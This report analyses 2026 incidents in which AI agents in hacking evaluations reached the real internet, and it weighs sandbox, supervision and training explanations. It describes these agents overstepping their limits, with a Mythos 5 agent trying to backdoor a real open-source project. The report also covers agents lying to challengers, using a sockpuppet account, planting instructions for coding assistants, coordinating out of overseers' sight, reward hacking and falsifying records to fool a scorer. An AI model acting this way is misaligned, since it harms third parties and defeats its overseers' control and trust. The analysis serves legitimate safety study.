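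The companies differ on who left the connection open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says both could have checked the environment's internet access beforehand and watched the runs more closely. Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular alone for the misconfiguration. Irregular says the access was unintentional and plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also says some realistic tests need controlled internet access. If Irregular offers tests both with and without internet access, a customer could easily misunderstand which it was getting, although neither company has said that this happened.

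These incidents were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first search found six such runs in about 141,000, which is consistent with that rate. But the rate includes all the runs in which the model solved its task normally or gave up early. It could be far higher among runs in which a model has lost its target and still has hours left, but neither company has published that figure.

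### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 actions, spread over 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in a single run. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so AISI warns that they were not separate incidents.

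That agent was attempting a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that the intended victim will later install. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how it chose its target. The agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a public software project whose name matched a keyword from the simulated network's theme. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. It concluded that if it could add malicious code to the software that one of the developers maintained, a machine inside the exercise would install the update, giving the agent control of it. Neither developer was connected to AISI or the test.

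Over about 34 hours, the agent tried to get its code into the project. It submitted a proposed change on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The change contained a working bug fix and a hidden component for installing malware. If the project had accepted the change, it would have compromised the computers of anyone working on the code, and later of anyone who downloaded the finished program.

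When a bystander warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the malicious component and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. It went through three versions of the malware, replacing each one after someone caught it. It also used a second account, posing as an ordinary user, to claim to have reviewed the code and found no problem. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, the agent planned the timing of the second account's comment so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.

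The agent also approached the maintainers privately, sending five file transfers under invented identities. Two contained malicious code, and the agent used the other three to try to persuade a maintainer to accept the change. It also hid instructions where AI coding assistants might read them, so that a developer's own tools would run the code. None of this worked, and the maintainer closed the proposal. The agent was considering using a new identity to continue. AISI's staff shut down every run on 28 July, within an hour of a security alert about unusual data leaving the institute's systems.

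AISI has found no real-world harm from these tests. In the closest call it describes, an outsider was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have accepted one change because it did fix a bug.

This behaviour seems worse than anything in the four Claude incidents at Irregular. In those, the models mostly attacked machines, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. The agent in AISI's test lied to people who had challenged it and covered up what it had done. AISI says nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and that it had not before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The agent may have thought it was deceiving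 characters in an exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real but apparently still took the developers to be part of the scenario.

Agents in this test also found ways to help each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent, almost certainly a Mythos 5 agent, had left in public. It used the token to look for a way into the simulated network, and registered accounts with several outside services. Its other unsanctioned action was to make a server reachable from the internet that held attack code for a machine in the exercise, but this setup did not work.

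The similarity to OpenAI's message board is striking, given that these agents came from different companies and had only GitHub in common. But the scale was much smaller, and AISI reports no division of labour like that among OpenAI's agents.

The Hacker News cautions that the split of 17 actions by Mythos 5 to 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol is a count and not a rate, because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, since one agent was responsible for so many of the actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The gap is still large, but AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs and does not say how those runs were divided between the models. The runs were also not independent, because later agents could pick up what earlier ones had left behind. These numbers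 justify more suspicion of Mythos 5, but they don't reliably measure the difference between the models.

Across all seven models, agents broke the rules in about 8% of AISI's runs, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's. AISI counted relatively minor actions, such as opening accounts with outside services, while Irregular and Anthropic counted attacks on real organisations. AISI's agents also had internet access from the start, whereas most agents in Irregular's tests probably never discovered they had it. Even so, a gap this large suggests that Irregular's rate was low more because the models didn't find the connection than because they showed restraint.

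AISI accepts that its choices contributed. It had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The misconfigured instructions led some agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so AISI does not think the mistake fully explains the misbehaviour.

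AISI's test also casts some doubt on Anthropic's July suggestion that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's instructions included a written scope, and Mythos 5 still targeted outsiders. But they didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for or forbid them to deceive people, so more complete rules might have worked better.

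### An alignment evaluation in October

A more recent case came from what Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes as a third-party alignment evaluation. This examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it is able to do, as a hacking test does. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 that involved Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

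How to interpret this case depends heavily on the agents' instructions. Testers in a cyber evaluation tell the agent to attack something, so an agent that attacks the wrong target was at least told to attack. An alignment evaluation may contain no such instruction. If the agents had an ordinary task and started probing a website on their own initiative, their behaviour would be harder to excuse than that of Opus 4.7, which was looking for a company it had been told to hack. If they were acting out an attack in an invented scenario, the case would closely resemble Irregular's. Epoch AI's summary mentions neither the instructions nor how the agents got online, so the case is weak evidence for either reading. Either way, precautions that applied only to hacking tests would not have covered it.

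### Three routes to the internet

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic distinguishes the incidents at Irregular, where a misconfiguration left the internet accessible, from the one at AISI, where the testers had deliberately provided access. In OpenAI's July tests, the agents instead exploited flaws in a server to get past limits that OpenAI had set.

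These categories overlap a little. Mythos 5 needed credentials to get online at Irregular, and the internal research model had to send its traffic through other machines, so "open by mistake" does not mean that every agent could simply connect. OpenAI's agents started with a server that was meant to fetch software from the internet for them. Google's case probably belongs with the others at Irregular, even though the Journal's headline called it a "breakout", because Irregular attributes most of the problems in its tests to its controls on internet access.

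The route also affects how much blame a model deserves for misreading its situation. Anthropic's models at Irregular were misled, because their instructions said they had no internet access when they did. AISI reports no such false statement in its own test, where the agents had internet access as a tool. A false statement about internet access therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, although it may have made the behaviour at Irregular more likely.

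| Route to the internet | Test and model | How the agent got online | How the activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke out | OpenAI's July tests: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploited flaws in a package server | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| Open by mistake | Irregular: early Claude Opus 4.6 | Through machines in the exercise | Token budget ran out |
| Open by mistake | Irregular: Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct connection | Company's server stopped responding |
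| Open by mistake | Irregular: Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials found in the exercise | Session timed out |
| Open by mistake | Irregular: Anthropic's internal research model | Through machines in the exercise | Model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Open by mistake | Irregular: an OpenAI model | Misconfigured environment | Not disclosed by OpenAI |
| Open by mistake | Irregular: Meta's Muse Spark | Misconfigured environment | Unclear |
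| Open by mistake (probably) | Irregular: Google's Gemini | Probably a misconfigured environment | Model stopped each time, according to Google |
| Open by design | AISI: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Access provided for downloading tools | AISI shut down the runs |
| Unclear | Trajectory Labs' alignment evaluation | Unclear | Unclear |

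## Three accounts of what failed

People who agree about what the agents did still disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the test environment and the people supervising it, and others blame the way developers trained the models. Still others argue that nobody should have run such powerful agents under these conditions without first showing it was safe. The accounts overlap, and several of the organisations involved have held more than one of them since July.

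### Blaming the environment and its supervision

Anthropic put this case most clearly when it announced its first three incidents in July. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it said the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so looking real is not clear evidence that a target is real. A model that has been wrongly told it is offline, and believes it, may then mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also contrasted Claude, which used an open path, with OpenAI's agents, which broke out.

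Security practitioners reach a similar conclusion. A threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that "instructions, policies and safety guardrails cannot compensate for weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure". The manager compares this to ordinary office security, where a company may forbid an employee to read certain files but leave the employee able to open them. Security teams should assume that a capable agent will find every path they leave open. OpenAI also concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

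Ciaran Martin, who founded and ran the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together because the agents got online in such different ways. But he sees one failure in all of them: nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

The practitioners' argument is stronger than Anthropic's because it doesn't depend on what the model believed. An enforced boundary stops an agent whether it is genuinely confused or knows exactly what it is doing. Anthropic's July argument depended on the confusion being genuine, and in September Anthropic concluded that it mostly wasn't. The company now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic regrets making strong claims about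 what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. But it still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly plays down the Hugging Face attack. In his view, OpenAI asked a model to solve a hacking challenge and the model came up with a quirky but rational plan. His reading would be more convincing if the instructions had left the method open, as they did in the Claude cases. In ExploitGym the agents had to use one assigned flaw in one piece of software, so breaking into another company broke the task's rules as well as the law. The essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that OpenAI may have botched its testing environment, but argues that people who describe the attack as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

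### Blaming the training

OpenAI says that its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It names four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. In one example of the last pattern, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

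A sandbox flaw explains how these agents got out, but not why one of them accepted permission from a stranger on a message board. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part, so the environment did not force agents to join. OpenAI also found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

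OpenAI accepts that, along with training, missing safeguards and monitors and a flawed sandbox contributed to the failure. This makes its admission about the models more credible than it would be if OpenAI were using it to excuse poor security.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar position in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project and concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning tended towards whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. They also tested other models in similar simulated scenarios and found related problems in several, though usually less often than in Mythos 5.

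AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". This definition fits AISI's own incident a little awkwardly, because the agents' instructions had not ruled out deceiving people. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers were relying on training to supply a limit they had not written down. It is fair to say that Mythos 5's training failed to supply that limit, but relying on it was also a mistake in supervision.

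Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself and not her employer, takes a darker view of the Hugging Face attack. She had expected to find a few agents that had got loose separately and wanted the answers to their tasks, and the scale of their cooperation surprised her. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worries that a future group of agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks they may be able to do so within about six months.

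This judgement about severity is hard to check. Cotra acknowledges that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. But she did read the records, and her central point doesn't depend on the takeover forecast. If the agents had wanted to fool people, better containment would have been a less reliable solution.

In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that better infrastructure will not be enough if models keep improving. He thinks developers need to fix how they train models, but says nobody knows how to do that. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, gives a simpler explanation in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, saying that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to. On his account, developers may only have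 left that training out, whereas OpenAI suspects that its training rewarded the wrong thing.

### Blaming the decision to run the tests

The organisations that ran the tests come closest to making this argument. AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider open internet access and now wants its staff to justify such access each time. It says "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The institute stopped its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most of its evaluations only around the start of October, after the first round of security improvements described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

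OpenAI moved in the same direction with training. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". He suspects that misbehaviour in its newer models prompted this at least as much as the July attack did.

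Together, these positions imply that the people who want to start a run should have to give a positive reason for thinking it is safe, beyond the absence of incidents so far. Developers test a model because they don't yet know what it can do, but a sandbox is only secure against agents up to a certain level of ability, so nobody knows before the test whether the sandbox is good enough. Past tests without incident offer less reassurance with each new model, particularly if AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them, as CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) contends.

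The argument is strongest against OpenAI's restart on 7 July, two days after it discovered the takeover of its package server. It is weaker against AISI, which had chosen the open connection but had no comparable warning. It is weakest against Anthropic, which thought its agents were sealed off but made the mistake of not checking.

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends AISI's experiment in Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice". Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI had adopted a common setup, and that open internet access was standard in its own hacking tests at the time. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the institute exists to identify new behaviour of this kind.

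Narayan has a good reply to people who want such testing to end, but it is weaker against those who want stricter conditions, because the software maintainers the agent tried to deceive had never agreed to take part. Hobbhahn also thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start, which puts his view fairly close to Martin's.

### Separating supervision from training

A thought experiment can help separate a supervision failure from a training failure, though neither the companies nor AISI has adopted it as a standard.

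Supervision failed if the same model would have caused no harm in an environment that a careful tester would have provided. Training failed if a model that behaves as its developer intends would have caused no harm in the original environment.

This test depends heavily on how "careful" and "intends" are defined. No harm would occur if the tester put the agent on a computer with no network, or if the model refused every request, so the test is useful only with a reasonable standard for both the tester and the model.

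Anthropic had meant the exercise that produced the malicious Python package to be offline, which gives a clear standard for judging the tester. Without a connection, Mythos 5 might have reasoned just as recklessly and built the same package, but it could not have published the package on the real registry, and no outside company would have installed it.

Even with the connection open and the false instructions in place, a model that had acted on Mythos 5's early doubts would not have published the package. Even in July, Anthropic thought that going to such lengths fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever Mythos 5 believed about its surroundings.

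Models differ in how often they begin such an attack. When Anthropic replayed the UK incident from a fixed point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, the journalist Sweta Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Either change would prevent the same harm, so the package incident was both a supervision failure and a training failure. The harm required an open connection and a model that would use it to attack an outsider. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in ten has an open connection and that a model with such a connection attacks an outsider one time in a hundred. One run in a thousand then does harm (1/10 × 1/100). Closing every connection would prevent all of that harm, and so would training the model never to attack outsiders. There is therefore no good way to divide the blame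 by percentage, since each failure could be said to account for 100% of it.

Multiplying the chance that a path is open by the chance that the model uses it is too simple for OpenAI's case, because the agents there opened the connection themselves. A more capable model raises both chances. The same sandbox might have been adequate for an older model, so "the environment failed" and "the model was too capable for it" can describe the same event.

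In the UK case, by contrast, internet access was deliberate, so changing it means reversing a decision rather than fixing a fault. This makes it harder to separate blaming supervision from blaming the choice to run the test.

Sometimes the test mainly supports one account, as with the early version of Opus 4.6 that could not quit its task. A better-behaved model could also have avoided the break-in, but only by doing nothing until its budget ran out.

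### What depends on the label

Each account leads to different fixes. In July, Anthropic mostly promised better checks on its test environments and suppliers and closer monitoring of transcripts, although it also planned more training against the behaviour in the package case. After it changed its mind about the models, it added pre-release tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. If a developer fixed only its sandboxes, the model could still misbehave in the next environment, but fixing only the model would mean relying on a change that the developer cannot fully verify. Engineers are much better at closing a network connection than at removing a model's tendency to rationalise, which may make the supervision account attractive even where it is incomplete.

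How the failure is classified also affects who is responsible for the harm. The developer is responsible for a training failure, even if another company hosted the test. If the failure was the decision to start a run, the person who approved it is responsible. Responsibility for a supervision failure falls on whoever built, ran and should have watched the environment, which in the Irregular cases means at least two companies. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a generous position that leaves open how much of the responsibility was Irregular's. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a contract can define the targets correctly while the environment is wrong, and that the customer often cannot inspect the environment.

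Each organisation has an interest in which account is accepted. A developer that sells a model would rather blame the harness. Irregular's view that the incidents show nothing notable about any particular model suits the developers that pay it. Anthropic's September revision went against the company's commercial interest, which is a reason to take it more seriously than the July statement. AISI found fault with another organisation's model after its own badly configured test, but it has been open about its part. Cappos would spread responsibility more widely, because competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls that their rivals do without.

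For other users of these models, the most important question is whether the same model is safe elsewhere. If false instructions and an open connection were the only problems, Mythos 5 should behave well wherever its instructions are true. If training left it willing to rationalise harm, it could also do so in other long and difficult tasks. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and production safeguards are on. Yet in October it said the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond hacking challenges. OpenAI's agents give some reason for concern, since they first left notes for one another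 and looked for ways to get online during ordinary training tasks.

### Four questions of fact

If developers rewarded this behaviour during training, they can look for the tasks that rewarded it and change them. If training only failed to prevent it, the fix is less obvious, and models from developers that made no particular mistake could have the same tendency.

Anthropic's July defence depends on the models having made an honest error in thinking that their targets were not real. The defence is much weaker if the models knew the truth or avoided finding out. But if a model would attack regardless of what it believed, its belief would matter less than it first seems.

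Better monitoring would have prevented the harm, even with the same models and faulty sandboxes, if an alert had reached someone with the authority to end the run before the agents did any damage. But a monitor that relied on the agent's own explanation of its actions might have let the attack continue.

It is fair to criticize the testers for starting the runs only if they could have checked beforehand, with reasonable effort, whether the runs were safe enough, and the check would have given them reason to wait.

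## Did training teach the behaviour?

OpenAI's agents first left notes for one another and first tried to get online during training, about two months before the break-in. This matters because training, unlike an evaluation, changes the model. Software uses the model's scores to adjust it, so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely next time.

### How a grader can reward a forbidden shortcut

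In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores each attempt. If the grader checks only the final result, the score doesn't reflect how the model reached it.

Suppose a training task is broken, so that no permitted method works. The agent tries the permitted methods, fails, and looks for another way. It finds a loophole that the task's designers overlooked and uses it to produce the right result. The grader gives full marks, and training reinforces whatever the agent did along the way, including persisting after the permitted methods failed and using the loophole.

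A few broken tasks can have a large effect. In one common version of the method, the software compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If seven of eight agents attempting a broken task stay within bounds and score 0, and the eighth crosses a boundary and scores 1, the average is 1/8. The attempt that crossed the boundary is 7/8 above average, and each of the others is 1/8 below it. Training then makes crossing more likely and staying within bounds a little less likely.

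On a working task, the same shortcut is reinforced much less. If six agents solve the task properly, one takes the shortcut and one fails, the average score is 7/8. The shortcut then scores only 1/8 above average, the same as each proper solution. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't describe its scoring in this detail, but any grader that checks only results will have some version of this problem.

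An agent that stops and reports the fault also scores 0, the same as one that failed through incompetence.

### Two tasks from OpenAI's training

When OpenAI searched its training records after the July attack, it found cases of the behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent used a flaw in this setup to get the original, then copied it into its submission. It had briefly considered whether this was allowed, but concluded that it only needed to solve the task. OpenAI says that the copy earned a reward and that training then reinforced the behaviour.

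Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that this task was broken. The proper method was probably just slower and less certain than copying.

In the other task, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on a local machine, with an "updated" time showing a particular date and hour. The task was impossible as set because the interface had no way to set the time. After searching its environment widely, the agent discovered that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed. The agent used this control to give itself full administrator rights, changed the time, and again received a reward.

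The second agent harmed nobody and produced exactly what it was instructed to, but a human contractor would probably have asked whether taking over the machine was acceptable. The agent received the reward after treating a missing feature as an obstacle to get around, which is roughly how the July agents treated their missing internet access.

OpenAI is more cautious about the link between these rewards and the attack. In its shorter August account, it writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to similar conduct by HPIM, the internal research model behind most of the attack. There is a record of training rewarding some shortcuts, but it is much harder to establish whether those rewards changed what HPIM did in July.

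### What OpenAI found in its past runs

OpenAI used AI monitors to review chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It had improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July, which nobody had known to look for when the runs took place.

| Behaviour in training | Training covered | Change over training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | Runs that contributed to HPIM | Rose |
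| Probing the environment and infrastructure out of bounds | Part of one contributing run | Rose |
| Unauthorised communication of any kind | One contributing run | Roughly flat |
| Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data | One contributing run | Rose sharply |

Most of the cheating was mundane, with agents finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a code project. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want such shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating in training. For example, finding a ready-made fix in a project's history saves time in ordinary engineering work but is cheating during a test.

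Probing is closer to what happened in July. This behaviour included looking for hidden files or grading code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of the tools provided. OpenAI found it especially common when tools or internet access the agent expected were missing or faulty.

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found their own ways to do this. Typically, one agent would leave a note in shared storage as a memory aid, and another would find it and realise that there was another agent. OpenAI thinks the agents were generalising from their training with the official tool.

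Agents did not communicate without permission more often as training went on, but serious cases became more common. Rewards would produce roughly this pattern, because a shared answer might earn full marks while a stray note earns nothing. However, OpenAI plots the serious cases on an expanded scale, so a steep curve can still represent a small share of all runs.

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

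The July evaluation provides a different kind of evidence, about the conditions under which agents misbehaved. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). If OpenAI counted each task only once, the board covered at most about 213 tasks (198/0.93), including at most about 15 of the 700 solved ones.

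This is strong evidence that mainly stuck agents used the board, but weaker evidence that being stuck made them misbehave. An agent that solves its task has no reason to continue, so agents with unsolved tasks would have had more time to find the board even if all agents were equally inclined to join.

Having an unsolved task was also not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board could be at most 27% of them. The share would be lower if OpenAI launched more agents.

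An unsolved task also isn't necessarily impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited with the assigned flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above OpenAI's 198. The difference may be because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so its models could have "solved" some impossible tasks by using a different flaw.

OpenAI also compared agents by how much reasoning it had allowed them, and found that those with larger allowances were more likely to take part in the message board. This comparison comes from the July evaluation, not from training, so it doesn't show the habit growing stronger as training went on. Agents with larger allowances may just have had more time to find the board. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of finding it each hour, its chance of having found it would be about 10% after 10 hours and about 39%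 after 50.

The agents' persistence came partly from training. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Persistence is one of the main things customers want from an agent when a task can be solved, so a developer can't simply train it away.

### How far the training evidence goes

The curves come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has checked them. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting that its training was at fault, but badly rewarded tasks are also a fairly comfortable finding for a developer, since it knows how to fix them.

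A rising curve doesn't show that rewards caused the rise. HPIM presumably became more capable over the same run, so it could have found openings it had earlier missed. Tasks may also have become harder or broken more often as training went on, giving agents more reason to probe. OpenAI's monitors can count how often the behaviour occurs, but they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The most direct test would be to train a second copy of the model without the rewarded shortcuts and see whether it behaves better. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed such experiments, called ablations. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data. The terms METR agreed with OpenAI the next day did not cover training.

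Training a second copy would be very expensive. A cheaper check would be to give the same broken task to versions of HPIM saved at different points in its training. This would rule out a change in the tasks as the explanation, but not the later versions' greater capability.

OpenAI has run one relevant experiment, a test built after the attack to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the product version of the harness and its standing instructions could cut this to less than 1% of the original rate. At least in the test, then, ordinary instructions could largely suppress whatever tendency training had left in the model. That makes leaving them out in July look worse, but the result is only weak evidence of where the tendency came from.

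Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole record would have seen both. METR suggests they may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. An agent trained this way might come to act as if nobody reads its reasoning. METR isn't sure, and thinks the agents could also have got the idea from ExploitGym's paper or from general knowledge.

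The agents' reasoning is only weak evidence against the training explanation. It doesn't read as though they remembered a trick from training. The agent that started the main board noticed that it could create folders, and only hours later realised that their names could carry messages. Others were astonished to find other agents there. But reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency without leaving any memory of the episodes that produced it, much as a person can have a habit without remembering how it began.

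HPIM's training can't be the whole explanation, because other models did similar things. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The model that broke back into OpenAI's systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but its later training was different. Before any of this became public, METR had documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Either several developers rewarded the same kind of shortcut, or reinforcement learning tends to produce this behaviour unless a developer works hard to prevent it.

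OpenAI calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents all at once. That is a reasonable description of the attack's scale, but it fits less well with OpenAI's finding that the same kinds of behaviour were growing during training, or with its later disclosures. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including Australia's public health insurance system, a service for distributing Ruby software and a German coding forum.

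Training probably strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI has identified rewarded examples and a plausible mechanism, and the increases are in the expected direction. But the evidence can't show how much of the July attack those rewards explain, or whether HPIM would have stayed within bounds without them.

### Poor supervision during training

The earlier test for a supervision failure was whether the same model would have done harm in a properly run environment. That test does not cover how the model was trained, and some of the environments HPIM was trained in were faulty.

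OpenAI began training HPIM and several other research models in May and June. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents used the package server for both. OpenAI acknowledges that HPIM was trained while the server provided this unintended message board and internet connection, and that the habit of using it to get online developed during that training.

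Those environments also contained broken tasks. OpenAI tries to repair them, but says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration mistakes make it hard to guarantee, at the scale of its training runs, that every problem has a proper solution. This is believable, and it is a reason to watch how agents respond to the broken tasks that remain, because each one can reward an agent for getting around a limit.

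If OpenAI had followed up on what its internal team saw in late May, it could have closed the connection and stopped rewarding attempts that had used it. It isn't clear how much of HPIM's training remained, so this might have prevented much of the habit or only a little. Either way, a failure to supervise training may have contributed to the behaviour that later seemed to come from the training itself.

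The two failures are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. Once a model has learned a habit, fixing the environment that taught it doesn't change the model. HPIM's agents were leaving notes again within days of the package server's rebuild. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of HPIM and models derived from it.

A habit could also spread between models, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output. A faulty task in one training run could then affect a product that was not trained on that task. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of models it never releases, including those whose output it uses to train others.

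### Changing what training rewards

OpenAI's most relevant change is that it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example of eight attempts, an agent that reported the fault would now score 1 and the one that crossed the boundary would score 0, so training would discourage crossing the boundary instead of reinforcing it.

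Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken works only if the grader can identify broken tasks. That can be hard. In ExploitGym, nobody knows exactly which of the 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. Rewarding every agent that declares a task impossible would make giving up the easiest way to score well on hard problems, while rewarding none of them would leave agents with no incentive to report broken tasks. Checking in advance that tasks are solvable would reduce the problem, but not for research questions whose answers nobody has.

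A grader that catches only some violations may also teach agents to take shortcuts that are harder to detect, because they lose points only for the ones it catches. OpenAI plans to make its graders more sensitive and consistent, and to train models to be more honest about what they have done. Both should help, but neither entirely removes the incentive to take shortcuts that graders miss.

Other changes address the temptations agents faced in July. OpenAI is building training tasks in which agents must stay within their permissions even when they come across exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive agents. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It will add more material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the data models learn from before reinforcement learning begins. It also plans to set thresholds for intervening during a run.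 Previously, nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for intervening.

To make some of these changes, OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

The first results are mixed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The company attributes the improvement to changes in training, from the data used at the start to the grading of reinforcement learning.

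Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs in simulated hacking exercises, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did so, in a smaller set of tests. In some runs Astra continued even after the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

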